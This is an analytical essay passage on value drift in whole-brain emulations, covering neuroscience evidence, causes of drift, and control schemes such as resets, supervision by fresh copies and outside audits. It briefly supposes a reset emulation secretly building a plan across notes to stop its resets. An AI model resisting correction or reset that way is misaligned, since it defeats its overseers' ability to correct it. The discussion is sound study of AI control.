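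Park and colleagues also checked whether each simulation resembled the particular person or just people in general. Simulations based only on demographic facts agreed with the real person 61 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation, which knew nothing about the person, 75 per cent of the time. Simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed with the person 73 per cent of the time and with the generic simulation 64 per cent. Operators could repeat this check on an emulation every few years to see whether it was becoming more like the average person, which might happen slowly if the builders had filled gaps in their measurements with typical values.

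An emulation's answers can also drift while staying as consistent overall as the original person's. Suppose a woman answers 100 questions about honesty, and on retaking the test she typically changes 20 answers, 10 becoming stricter and 10 more lenient. Her emulation also changes 20 answers, but all of them become more lenient. If each change were equally likely to go either way, this would happen only about once in a million tests. Operators should therefore record the direction of the changes as well as their number.

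### Why early success can mislead

An emulation could pass every test when it first runs because its errors happen to cancel out. Some of the best evidence for this comes from a small circuit in lobsters and crabs that drives part of the stomach in a steady three-part rhythm.

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a simplified model of the circuit with three neurons and seven synapses. They combined five or six versions of each neuron with five or six possible strengths for each synapse, which gave 20,250,000 different circuits. About 20 per cent of these produced the right sequence of bursts. The researchers compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each cycle, and 452,516 circuits were within the lobsters' range on all 15 features. Two of the circuits had very similar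 rhythms even though every property the researchers compared differed at least threefold.

Some parameters still mattered a great deal. The synapses could range in strength from 0 to 100 units, but one synapse was stronger than 3 in only 0.1 per cent of the successful circuits. *Models wagging the dog* (Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues) questioned the conclusion that real nervous systems vary so widely, since a model may work with parameters that no animal has. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) cites experiments on animals that found two- to sixfold variation in many of the important parameters, which is narrower than the model allowed but still wide.

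Mammals may have similar flexibility. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation in Heterogeneous Dentate* describes 47 working models of a circuit in the hippocampal system. Four of them had similar activity and were similarly good at telling patterns apart, although their synaptic strengths were very different.

The hidden differences can appear under stress. In *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013) isolated the neurons that set the pace of the crab's rhythm and warmed them from 7 to 31°C. At moderate temperatures, the neurons sped up much as the intact circuit does. Above 23°C, some sped up further, some slowed down and many stopped. In *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, Alonso and Marder (2020) built 36 models that kept a normal rhythm between 10 and 25°C. At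 higher temperatures, models failed for different reasons. Removing the same electrical current from a model could also have different effects at cool and warm temperatures.

Changes in acidity gave similar results. *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly* (Haley, Hampton and Marder, 2018) reported that crabs' stomach and heart rhythms generally survived between pH 6.1 and 8.8, but that individual animals differed greatly at the extremes. In *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations* (Hampton, Kedia and Marder, 2024), the stomach rhythm failed at lower temperatures when heat was combined with extreme acidity or alkalinity than with heat alone. The rhythm showed little difference until shortly before it failed.

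Giving an emulated person a memory test in a quiet room is loosely like testing a crab's stomach in cool water, since neither is under much stress. The emulation might keep its promises in an ordinary week, as the original did, but behave quite differently when exhausted, grieving and short of money all at once. The comparison suggests testing commitments under pressure, including several pressures at once. The operators would have to make an emulated person miserable on purpose, and they would need to know how the original behaved under similar pressure, which few people leave good records of.

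Circuits that behave alike today may also differ in how well they tolerate later changes, and this bears more directly on value drift. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* describes 100 models of the same stomach circuit with similar activity. When the researchers randomly altered the models' parameters, some lost their rhythm more easily than others. All were more sensitive to changes in the neurons' own electrical properties than to changes in the synapses. If human brains are similar, this would be a problem for builders, because a wiring map leaves out many of these electrical properties. The journal's reviewers noted that the result still needs to be tested in other circuits.

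### How much a wiring map settles

Fixing the wiring rules out many wrong models, but not all. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) simulated a "teacher" network to stand in for a real brain. They gave a "student" network the same wiring but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons. Then they adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, and checked whether it also predicted the activity of the others.

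With the wiring map and enough recorded neurons, the student model predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance, but it failed without the map. The number of recorded neurons needed depended on the complexity of the network's activity, not the network's size. This is encouraging for brain emulation, because builders might need to record only a small fraction of a person's neurons before the scan. But nobody knows how complex the activity of a whole human brain is by this measure, and predicting activity is easier than predicting how the network will learn over the next ten years.

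*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* reports a similar result for real wiring. It tested models that had the complete wiring of the fly's visual system but random values for the properties of its neurons and synapses. These models correctly predicted whether cells preferred light or dark, but were poor at predicting which direction of motion cells responded to. They predicted both well only after the researchers trained them on a visual task.

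Researchers can best measure how misleading a good match is when they already know the right answer. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest generating artificial brain tissue on a computer, cutting it into virtual slices and checking whether the reconstruction software recovers the true network. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulated zebrafish in a similar way. Among the models that had no information about the wiring, the one that scored highest had the wrong mechanism. One group of neurons in it should have depended on signals from another group but mostly relied on signals circulating within its own group, in effect using memory instead of sensory input.

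The researchers then pushed the models into an extreme state and watched them recover. The model with the wrong mechanism oscillated when it should have settled. A second model, built with information about which neurons in the two groups were connected but not how strongly, recovered almost exactly as the simulated fish did. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* reports a similar problem with recordings from mice. Generic networks fitted to the animals' normal activity poorly predicted what happened when researchers disturbed the brain with light, and adding some biological constraints improved the predictions.

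An emulation might give the same answers as the original person without reproducing the process behind them. If its builders adjusted it until it matched tests the person took before the scan, those tests could no longer show much about its accuracy. The builders would need to reserve some results only for checking. A stronger check would be to disturb the emulation in a way they had also disturbed the living brain, then compare the responses.

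### A copy that trains beside the brain

Greg Egan's short story "Learning to Be Me" (1990) is set in a world where the original brain stays available for comparison. People carry a small computer called the jewel in their skulls. It receives the same sensory signals as the brain, and a device called the teacher continually compares their responses and adjusts the jewel when they differ. Eventually, surgeons remove the brain and the jewel takes control of the body. One day the narrator finds that his body no longer does what he wants. He works out that he is the jewel and that his teacher has stopped working, so his thoughts have diverged from those of the brain, which still controls the body. Surgeons later remove the brain, and he takes over.

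In Egan's story, the jewel matched the brain almost perfectly while the teacher was correcting it, but this did not show how the jewel would behave without correction. Builders with a similar teacher would need to switch it off while the brain was still alive, then follow both the brain and its copy for years. They would also need to compare lasting commitments rather than ordinary divergence, which may be most of what went wrong for Egan's narrator.

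One living original would still be a weak standard for detecting small changes. The builders could run hundreds of copies and calculate their average very accurately, but they would have only one brain to compare it with, and chance events would have shaped that brain's last ten years too. The smallest shift they could detect with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level would be about 2.8 standard deviations (1.96 + 0.84), 14 times as large as the smallest shift that 800 copies could reveal between two levels of precision. They would learn more by measuring the doubtful parameters directly in the living brain, such as how fast it clears dopamine.

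## Other causes of changed values in emulations

If an emulated person's values change, a simulation error may not be the cause. The person may have spent centuries without a biological body, thinking 1,000 times faster than old friends and living alongside thousands of their own copies. Any of these conditions could change someone's values even if the emulation had no numerical or model error. Nobody has measured such effects in an emulated person, so the evidence consists of arguments and comparisons with ordinary life.

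The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes in detail how emulated people, whom he calls "ems", might live. Many of his forecasts depend on his assumption that companies can copy ems cheaply and employ them in a competitive, lightly regulated economy.

### A different body and a different pace

A brain constantly receives signals from the body, such as hunger, tiredness and hormones. *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, an essay by a former student of Hanson's, argues that human minds evolved for life as hunter-gatherers and already cope badly with desks and sweets, and that life without a body would be a much bigger change. Builders could imitate the effects of sunlight, exercise and a suitable diet, but for every factor they controlled, there might be thousands they had never considered. The essay concludes that emulated people would almost certainly go insane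 quickly.

The evidence is far too weak to justify such a confident prediction of rapid insanity. People paralysed from the neck down lose most of the sensation from their bodies and usually stay sane, although their brains still receive hormones and some signals from their organs. Rapid insanity would also be easier to notice than slow value drift. For example, Hanson expects emulated people to live in comfortable virtual worlds without hunger, sickness or pain, and someone who spent decades like that might find it harder to sympathise with people who still suffered.

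An accurate emulation of a brain can still receive the wrong inputs if builders give it a crude simulated body or no body at all. If they instead leave out how the brain responds to a hormone, the emulation itself is inaccurate. The person might behave the same way in both cases.

Running at high speed could change people too. Hanson expects emulations to typically run at 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, a minute spent waiting for a biological friend to reply would feel like almost 17 hours, and four weeks of solitary confinement would pass in 40 minutes of ordinary time. Hanson's emulated people avoid this isolation by living among others who run at the same speed, but they would still lose touch with most people who knew them before the scan. If a biological friend objected to their broken promises once a month, they would experience about 83 years between objections.

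Losing friends who live at human speed could make simulation errors more harmful. Suppose these people provide half of the feedback that pulls a commitment back after it shifts. An emulation running 1,000 times faster than they do would lose almost all of that half, which would roughly double the lasting shift from any bias.

### Minds that grow old

Hanson expects emulated people to become mentally inflexible within a few centuries of experience and to retire because they can no longer compete with younger emulations. At 1,000 times human speed, three centuries of experience would take less than four months.

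He reasons that systems that adapt to one context tend to become fragile and harder to adapt to another, a claim he defends in *Why Does Software Rot?* He distinguishes a system's architecture from its content, which is whatever people can add or change without altering the rest. The more content a system has built on its architecture, the harder the architecture is to change. Similarly, a lawyer who had practised for 200 years might have so many habits resting on old assumptions that she could no longer rethink the assumptions.

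The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagrees about software. Linus Torvalds wrote the core of the Linux operating system for one type of personal computer, and it now runs much of the internet and underlies Android phones. Lemire considers it thousands of times more flexible than it was. Hanson replies that such systems last because their basic architecture suits a stable problem. In *More than death, fear decay*, he accepts that some generalist species are an exception, since they have stayed adaptable for very long periods.

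Wear in the cells may also explain much of the brain's decline, since muscles and livers deteriorate with age even though their tasks hardly change. A perfect emulation would reproduce that wear, including any dementia it caused. Builders could leave it out, but nobody knows how long the mind would then stay flexible.

An inflexible mind might keep its values unusually well. In the Dutch surveys, older generations' values were more stable than younger ones'. But an inflexible mind might also apply an old commitment badly in a new situation. For example, a judge who learned about fairness before anyone could copy people might never accept that two copies of a defendant deserve separate trials.

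Ageing could also change values in a consistent direction before the mind became inflexible. Hanson expects older emulated people to lie less and to be more trusting, agreeable and conscientious. He also expects most working emulations to have at least 50 years of experience. Their average values could therefore differ from those of the general population even if the simulations had no errors.

### Copies, competition and self-modification

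Copies of one person can come into conflict even when their values haven't changed. Forethought points out that people care partly about themselves, so each copy would pursue its own happiness. If a married man has himself copied, both copies will want to go home to the same wife. An operator who saw them quarrel might wrongly conclude that the values of one copy had drifted.

Over the years, copies who led different lives would also develop different values. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests preventing this by using copies who agree to exist for only a limited time. In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that when parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may diverge, and that finding and removing the differences could be expensive. But this divergence isn't value drift if the copies accept their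 experiences as good reasons for it.

Selection among copies could change a population's values even if no individual's values changed. Hanson expects competition to push pay down to near the cost of running an emulation, so employers would mostly copy the most productive people, who might work 12 hours a day. Suppose one copy in 1,000 cares less about colleagues, and employers copy such people 10 per cent more often than the others in each round. They would make up half the population after 73 rounds, or about six years at one round a month.

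This kind of selection could also turn random simulation errors into a bias. If errors made some copies slightly more generous and others slightly less, average generosity would stay the same at first, then fall once employers began to prefer the less generous copies.

Emulated people might also change their own values deliberately. Koene (2011), in *Embracing competitive developments*, expects some thinking beings to learn to modify their own reward mechanisms to gain more reward over time, and sees evidence that humans have already begun. An emulated person might be able to do this instantly. A father who felt guilty about working through his daughter's birthday could turn his guilt down a little. This might not be value drift, because he had a reason he accepted. But he would feel less guilt when deciding whether to turn it down again, and after ten such decisions he might no longer care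 about her birthday.

Shulman warns that competition could force most of the population to adopt an alteration that made people more productive, even if it risked insanity or changed values. Hanson is less worried about radical changes, because he thinks brains are too complex for more than a limited set of tweaks. He thinks people are more likely to reduce an inclination, such as their interest in art or parenting, than to lose a major ability. People could also modify themselves to strengthen a commitment they were afraid of losing.

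### Cultural drift

Hanson thinks some parts of a culture, such as its norms and marks of status, improve mainly through competition between whole cultures. One person can't easily live by different norms from everyone else, so a community has to try new norms together. He believes modern cultures change too fast, are too similar and face too little competition for this process to work well. He argues that norms are therefore drifting in harmful directions, and that falling birth rates are one consequence.

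*Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* argues that cultural drift could also be a problem for emulated people, because they too would get many of their values from their culture. It argues that there is no reason to expect their norms to drift much more or less than ours, relative to the speed of their lives. Competition would probably be harsher, since communities close to subsistence could die out if they had bad norms. The effect on cultural variety is harder to predict, because easy communication would encourage a single world culture, but groups might handle the change from biological to digital life in different ways.

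Hanson later became somewhat more hopeful. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he suggests that market competition could end cultural drift among AIs or emulated people. He thinks this could fail if people protected AIs from market forces or, out of great fear, forced them to follow human culture.

Hanson uses "drift" to mean movement away from norms that help a culture survive. Value drift, by contrast, depends on which reasons for changing a person would accept. Competition could reduce cultural drift while making value drift worse. For example, a community might prosper because its members had stopped keeping burdensome promises.

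Hanson thinks we should accept changes in digital minds' values if they are similar in style and degree to the changes biological people would have made. This resembles the counterfactual criterion for value drift. But as *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* points out, earlier people don't endorse the loss of their values in an ordinary human future either. Cultural change would affect even perfect emulations, as it does biological people. It usually happens over generations, but for emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, a century of it would take about five weeks.

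### Would these causes dwarf simulation error?

Operators could try to separate the causes by changing one condition at a time. Every cause in the table except simulation error would affect even a perfect emulation. The times are rough guesses and are measured as the emulated person experiences them.

| Cause | Time needed | Comparison that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or altered body | Days to years | The same brain model with a more realistic body |
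| Isolation and speed | Weeks to years | A copy living at human speed among old friends |
| Ageing | Decades to centuries | Copies saved at different ages and given the same new problem |
| Different experiences | Years | Copies of one person who have led different lives |
| Self-modification | Seconds to years | A copy without the modification |
| Selection among copies | Many rounds of copying | Copies that employers duplicated and copies they passed over |
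| Cultural drift | Generations | A copy living in a community with different norms |
| Simulation error | Days to decades | A copy with the same kind of life but higher precision or a corrected parameter |

Other causes would probably change a single person's values much more than a small simulation error would. Based on the Dutch surveys, people's underlying values seem to correlate at about 0.8 over twelve years, which implies that a person's position relative to other people typically moves by √(2 − 2 × 0.8), or about 0.63 standard deviations. A simulation bias of 0.01 standard deviations a year would add only 0.12 over the same period. Life as an emulation might also change people considerably more than ordinary life changed the people surveyed.

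An error too small to matter to one person could still be the main cause of change in a large group's average values. Suppose a company runs 1,000 people on software with this bias. If their ordinary changes go in independent directions, those changes largely cancel, and the group's average typically moves by 0.63/√1,000, or 0.02 standard deviations. The error still moves the average by 0.12 standard deviations, six times as much.

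Like a shared error, a crude virtual body or a change in the culture could push everyone in the same direction. The calculation shows that a small bias can matter, but not that it would outweigh every other shared influence.

Simulation error also has no connection to reasons, as with the wrong constant that made the accountant kinder. This distinguishes it from experience and argument, but not from every other cause in the table. A missing hormone doesn't provide reasons either, and selection among copies can change a population without persuading anyone.

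Someone who is grieving or overworked may realise that this is affecting their judgement and postpone a decision, but an emulated person with an unnoticed error in their serotonin system wouldn't know to do so. Once the operators find the error, though, they may be able to correct it without changing the person's job, friends or memories.

### Emulated people as trustworthy AI

The causes of changed values matter especially to people who hope to use emulations to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. An emulation of a trustworthy person could think much faster than the original while starting with the same values, and nobody would have to write those values down.

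Supporters regard this as evidence that a more capable mind can share the goals of a less capable one. They argue that a typical emulated person would care at least a little about the original and want to keep them safe. They think the agreement could be almost perfect for some people. Some also suspect that any AI perfectly aligned with a person would have to contain an emulation of them, because human values may be about as complicated as the minds that hold them. If so, an AI that kept learning what somebody wanted would gradually build a working copy of them.

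Even supporters expect drift to weaken this agreement between the original and the emulation. The two would have different experiences, so the emulation would have to keep studying the original to know what the original wanted. Supporters suspect that, under most conditions, near-perfect agreement would eventually decay into a general concern for the original's welfare. Accuracy would not guarantee good values either, since a perfect emulation of a cruel person would be cruel.

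Forethought also thinks that emulations would transfer human goals in great detail, but lists "many unnecessary forms of value-drift" among the drawbacks of emulations. It suggests modifying emulations to drift less, or controlling them through strong institutions. It expects newly designed AI to arrive sooner than emulations and to give its designers more control over its goals.

Such controls raise a moral problem if the emulation is a person. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that developers should avoid both creating AI that threatens humanity and mistreating AI that deserves moral consideration. These aims can conflict. In their example of an emulated person named Emma, confining her, watching her and modifying her goals might make other people safer but could seriously wrong her.

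Some critics think that emulation research does more harm than good, even though they agree that a finished human emulation would be roughly aligned. They argue that researchers would have to learn to reproduce parts of the brain long before they could reproduce a whole person. AI developers could use those parts to build more powerful systems without human values. Most projects would probably stop after producing dangerous knowledge but before producing a trustworthy emulation.

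The critics also describe how an emulation could slowly become less human. Builders who didn't understand how a particular kind of neuron learned might train a replacement until the whole system worked well, even if it didn't learn as the original would. The emulation could resemble the person for 30 seconds but gradually diverge as it learned by rules that no human brain uses.

It is hard to judge how much harm the research would do. The critics accept that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience so far, and think this is because neuroscience hasn't yet uncovered enough of how the brain works. They may be right, but their prediction is hard to test with so few past cases of borrowing. Partial emulations would also add less danger if AI developers reached the same abilities without them, which is quite possible if human emulation is still decades away.

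Ruling out simulation error isn't enough to show that an emulated person can be trusted with power. Shulman suggests carefully selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations, but someone who passed every test as a private citizen might still change after 300 years in office. Simulation error adds a further danger if copies of one trusted person staff a government. Their different jobs might lead them to disagree about many things, but the same wrong constant in the simulation could push all their judgements in the same direction, and they might take their agreement as a sign that they were right.

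## Resets, earlier copies and outside checks

An emulation's state is stored as numbers, so its operators can save it at any moment and restart the emulation from it later. A reset replaces a running emulation with an earlier saved state. An institution that fears a trusted emulation will change over 300 years in office could use resets to keep bringing back the version that first took the job. Some proposals for preventing value drift use resets or earlier copies, and others use people or software outside the emulation to check it.

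### Copies that agree to their own deletion

In Shulman's proposal, the operators start copies of one saved state and test them at length, using psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the running software, until they know what the person is loyal to. If the results satisfy them, they start as many copies as they have jobs for. Each copy works for a limited time. The operators then delete it, with its consent, and start a fresh copy of the same state, so no copy runs long enough for its values to move far from those tested.

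Many people would refuse such a job, so Shulman considers who might accept it. Some philosophers think that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, such as shared memories and intentions. Someone who agrees might think that being deleted and replaced by a copy saved the night before is no worse than forgetting a night of drinking. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a machine that destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman acknowledges that the survey asked about a single successor, not several copies living at once. Someone who regards deletion as death might still accept it for a cause, as a soldier might, if other copies can take over her projects.

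The testing would catch disloyalty already present in the saved state, and the deletions would limit later changes. But if a simulation error had made the person slightly less sympathetic to strangers than the original, the copies could still be loyal to their employer and pass the test. The scheme also offers less protection when a job takes time to learn. Shulman suggests saving a new state once a copy has learned what the task requires, and making later copies from that state. Those copies would all inherit any change in values that occurred during the learning.

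In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that operators can easily store and use in every part of a large system. Hanson doubts that values separate so neatly from the rest of a mind. He also thinks that relying on short-lived copies of one central version could greatly reduce innovation. If one copy learns surgery and another learns tax law, there may be no easy way to merge their skills, and the version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson also expects that selecting for more loyalty would weaken something else, such as mental agility, because biological and cultural evolution have long shaped human minds for loyal teams.

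Hanson would rely more on property rights, contracts and trade. A mind could agree to terms before it is copied, for example that its copies will start with certain resources and stop running when they can no longer pay their way. This may well be a cheaper way to organise work, but it doesn't preserve values. A contract can make a copy do its job after its values have changed, though it gives little protection if the values of the copies who enforce contracts have changed.

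A more extreme proposal is to emulate just one person, a scientist with Gandhi's ethics and Einstein's ability, run the emulation very fast with the mission of making the world safe, and reset it after every hour of experience. Only a book of notes survives each reset. A stable, thoughtful person has little time to change in an hour, but the notes take longer to read as they accumulate. Suppose the scientist reads 60 pages an hour, writes ten pages in an hour of full-time work, and has to read all the earlier notes before she starts. After ten resets, she spends 50 minutes of each hour reading, which leaves ten for work. Good summaries would slow the growth in reading time. Resetting her once a week would help more, but would also give her values more time to change.

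The notes could also carry drift from one hour to the next. If the scientist came to dislike the resets, she could write down part of a plan to stop them, and her next self could add to it. She could develop an argument for ruthlessness in the same way. Restricting her to plain text makes the notes easier to inspect, but she could still use them to argue for anything.

### Supervision by less-changed copies

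Shulman later developed a fuller scheme with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel in Forethought's analysis of how institutions could preserve values. They were thinking mainly of newly designed AI, but said much of their discussion could apply to modified emulations.

Workers need time between resets to learn difficult jobs, but an institution that never resets them has to trust minds that have been changing for years. Forethought suggests limiting the power of minds that have acted and learned for a long time, and leaving as much control as possible with relatively unchanged ones.

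Suppose the institution needs an emulated researcher to spend five years designing vaccines. It would proceed roughly as follows.

1. It experiments to find the smallest change to a trusted mind that provides the necessary skills, then tests the result thoroughly.
2. While the researcher works, copies that have spent much less time on the subject have to approve every new idea or design.
3. Testers regularly put copies of the researcher into simulated situations, with extra attention to emergencies and other high-stakes cases.
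4. The institution resets workers often if their tasks don't need years of background.
5. For the most important decisions, it starts many fresh copies of the original mind and gives them the evidence in different orders and with different summaries. These copies can advise on how to brief further copies, and they discuss the decision together.

The fifth step tests for one of Forethought's signs of drift, a judgement that depends on the order of the arguments. The second step would probably catch a researcher who had decided to release a virus, but would be less likely to catch one who gave patients' pain slightly less weight each year. This is because Forethought expects the supervisors only to stop catastrophic actions, not to judge the value of every choice.

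Supervisors also have to learn enough to follow the work, and what they learn might change them too. Forethought accepts that testers could drift after seeing the same information as the mind they are testing. If even a few of them noticed, they could raise the alarm, and the institution could reset both the testers and the researcher. Or a supervisor could watch only some parts of the researcher's mental activity, and so detect a change of goals without hearing the argument that caused it. With an emulated human, the supervisor would have to know which brain activity represents a goal, and a team can build an emulation without knowing this.

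Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, partly because it could choose AI designs that are easy to inspect. A brain emulation has the design of a human brain, so its operators would have less reason to be confident that they could eliminate drift.

### A yearly reset under a steady bias

All these schemes have the weakness that a reset removes accumulated change but not its cause. Suppose a faulty model of reward weakens an emulated doctor's commitment to telling patients the truth by 0.01 a year, where 1 is the typical difference between two people, and nothing in her brain or life reverses the change. After 50 years, the commitment has weakened by 0.5. If her operators instead restore her complete saved state every January, it weakens by 0.01 during each year and then returns to its original strength. Hourly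 resets would limit the change to about 0.000001.

A doctor who forgets all her patients every January isn't much use, so the operators might carry her memories forward. Some of the drift may come with them. She remembers comforting a frightened man with a small lie and being thanked for it, which makes the next lie easier. Let c be the share of the accumulated shift that returns with her memories. The shift just before the nth reset is

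xₙ = c·xₙ₋₁ + 0.01,

starting from x₀ = 0. If c is less than 1, the shift eventually settles at 0.01/(1 − c).

| Share of the shift that returns | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (complete reset) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Half | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nine tenths | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| All (same as no reset) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Nobody knows what c would be for a real person. It might be small if the doctor only read a diary of the past year, but close to 1 if the operators copied the synapses that had changed, because the same synapses could hold both a memory and a weakened scruple. Hanson's doubt that values can be separated from the rest of a mind is most relevant here.

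A reset also restores any error that was already in the saved state. Suppose the faulty reward model had made the doctor, from her first day, 0.2 less committed to honesty than the original. A complete yearly reset would keep her between 0.20 and 0.21 away from the original's values for as long as she ran.

A supervising copy would share this error. If the doctor ran for ten years without resets, she would be 0.3 away from the original's values. A fresh copy from the saved state would be 0.2 away, so it could notice a difference of only 0.1. A supervisor that had also run for ten years would notice no difference.

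Adding more copies to a vote can make a shared error worse. Forethought proposes majority votes among minds with slightly different backgrounds, but only as a remedy for drift that is effectively random. Suppose 101 copies of the doctor vote on a hard case, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of giving the answer the original would have endorsed. The majority gives that answer about 98 per cent of the time. If a shared error lowers each copy's chance to 45 per cent, the majority gives that answer only about 16 per cent of the time, so the patient would get it more often from a single copy.

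Resets can also hide the evidence of an error. Suppose the operators compare doctors running on the faulty model with doctors running on a corrected one, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1. By the sample-size formula, they need 64 copies in each group to detect a shift of 0.5, but 160,000 to detect a shift of 0.01. If they reset everyone each January, the shift never gets large enough to detect easily.

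Saved states are most useful once somebody has found the error by other means. The engineers can then correct the reward model and restart the doctor from a state saved before the error had done much damage. Without an early copy, they could correct the model, but her synapses would keep the changes made under the faulty one.

### Checks from outside

A check can reveal an error only if it doesn't depend on the same mistake. Independent auditors could keep the results of tests the person took before the scan, choose new tests without warning the operators, and inspect the software and its change history. They would be most useful against operators who had hidden a known problem or quietly reduced precision to save money. But if the auditors and the builders learned the same wrong theory of serotonin, the auditors would approve the mistake. They might also be lenient if the operators chose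 and paid them.

Shulman describes how rival states could enforce a treaty with joint inspections. Each state contributes copies of a person it trusts to a joint team. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering. All its members see the same data, and each can independently warn the world. Messages are short and public so nobody can hide a code in them, and regular resets stop the inspectors from taking secrets home. Operators could use similar teams to look for value drift. A team drawn from several originals might notice a change that affected only one of them, but members running on the same software could all share its bias.

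Friends and relatives can report changes that no test covers, such as a man no longer phoning his mother. They may get used to gradual changes, so an old friend who hasn't spoken to the emulation for ten years might notice more than a wife who talks to it every day. If a non-destructive scan left the original person alive, they could say whether they welcomed a change. But they would have been changing too, and their opinion at 70 might differ from the one they held when scanned at 40.

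A second emulation, built from the same scan by a different team with different software, could reveal mistakes that no copy of the first would show. It would be best at revealing programming errors and unusual modelling choices, but it would miss errors caused by synapses invisible in the scan, chemicals neither team knew about, and typical values both teams took from the same textbook. Suppose the first emulation's commitment to honesty is 0.30 too weak and the second's is 0.15 too weak, and that 0.10 of each comes from mistakes both teams made. The teams will see a difference of 0.15, but they can't learn from the comparison that both emulations are wrong or which is closer to the original.

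The second emulation would start with the person's mind as it was at the scan, so it would have to live for years before the teams could compare slow changes. Moving the first emulation, with all its later experience, onto the second team's software would be quicker. Linssen and Koene expect such moves to be possible in general if the two models have comparable architectures. If a model depends closely on one company's hardware, its owner may be stuck with that company, a problem they call "operator lock-in". They also note that a simulation makes it easy to replace every neuron of one type with another version from a library. Engineers could therefore start two copies of the doctor, give one copy another team's model of her dopamine neurons, and see whether the copies' honesty changed at different rates. Each test would create another person who might not want to be part of an experiment.

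Minimum standards would protect people who can't afford an elaborate audit. Linssen and Koene propose a legal and ethical framework with a minimum set of standardised tests, and suggest that rules on minimum fidelity, backups and protection against viruses could have a status similar to human rights. Such tests could detect missing plasticity or time steps that were far too long. They would be less effective at detecting an emulation that drifted from its original while staying within the normal human range. Operators would also have a reason to adjust their models until they passed the published tests, so regulators would need to keep some tests secret.

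Linssen and Koene suggest that an operator could be culpable if running someone for a long time at too low a fidelity damaged them. It would be hard to prove what caused the damage. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 people would lose a certain commitment anyway, and a cheap, low-precision plan raises this to 150. The plan causes 50 of the losses, but each of the 150 customers who lost the commitment can show only a one in three chance that the plan caused their loss. A court that required each of them to prove that the plan more likely than not caused it would reject every claim. If the court awarded each of them a third of the full compensation, the operator would pay the equivalent of 50 full claims.

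The threat of being sued for slow damage could also lead an operator to stop keeping the records that would reveal it, or to reset customers before it became measurable. A liability law would therefore need to specify which records and saved states the operator must keep, and who else may see them.

### What a reset does to a person

Shorter intervals between resets make each loss smaller without reducing the total. An hourly reset might erase a conversation, while a reset after ten years could erase a marriage. But operators who completely reset someone every hour for a year still erase the whole year, or 8,766 hours.

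Whether a reset kills anyone depends on what survival requires, and the philosophers in Shulman's survey were divided. Bradley and Saad argue that, by common-sense morality, destroying a person seriously wrongs them unless there is an unusual excuse, such as having no other means of self-defence. They think developers could hardly rely on that excuse if they had knowingly created the person they now feared.

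Operators could keep the later version in storage, so that somebody could restart it one day. Bradley and Saad reply that backups at best reduce wrongful destruction by multiplying wrongful creation. It is unclear when operators should make backups, or how they could ensure that nobody eventually destroys them. The later version might also stay in storage forever, in which case keeping it would do little to comfort her husband.

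Bradley and Saad's story of Emma suggests how operators who began resetting people for safety might continue for convenience. Her developers erase her memory when she makes choices they dislike, and regularly even when she behaves well, in case she has started to form subversive plans. They also roll her back to earlier states to avoid paying for her sleep or mental decline. They find that she does paperwork best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a pleasant holiday. Emma began as a blend of thousands of volunteers' brains, so no reset preserves the values of an original person.

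Bradley and Saad's story is deliberately extreme, and they don't present it as a prediction. They argue that uncertainty about whether Emma is conscious would not excuse her treatment, since even a 1 per cent chance that she has interests like a human's would require a justification. Among other policies, they tentatively suggest taxing treatment that would be wrong if the system deserved moral consideration. If the tax applied to resets, operators would have a financial reason to use fewer.

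### Moral growth and power

Resets erase moral improvements along with drift. If a man who thought women unfit to be judges had been emulated in 1950 and reset every year, each reset would have erased whatever he had learned from meeting impressive female judges. Forethought acknowledges that its strategies can suppress changes that come from reflection and learning as well as unwanted changes. An institution that feared drift enough might keep its members away from troublesome arguments, or even stop philosophical and technological progress altogether.

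A milder scheme would let the man appeal before each reset. He would explain his new opinion to a fresh copy of his 1950 self, describing the judges and their work. If he convinced the copy, the operators would keep the change. This would preserve changes that a person can explain to someone who hasn't lived through them, but it might erase changes that depend on long experience, such as what a parent learns from raising a disabled child.

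The same techniques could keep one set of values in power indefinitely. Shulman points out that a government could fill its army, police and bureaucracy with copies of one saved state and replace each copy after a short period of work. It could also assign one copy to watch every other resident. The government might use this power to enforce a liberal constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian state. Any simulation error in the saved state would last as long as the government did, and the officials who might otherwise have noticed the error would all share it.

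Forethought replies that some stability is valuable, for example to protect basic human rights or to prevent a worse set of values from becoming permanent. It suggests that an institution could resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A government that followed this advice might reset the officials who count votes but never reset voters. As long as those officials didn't also decide who counted as a voter, this would protect voters' moral growth.

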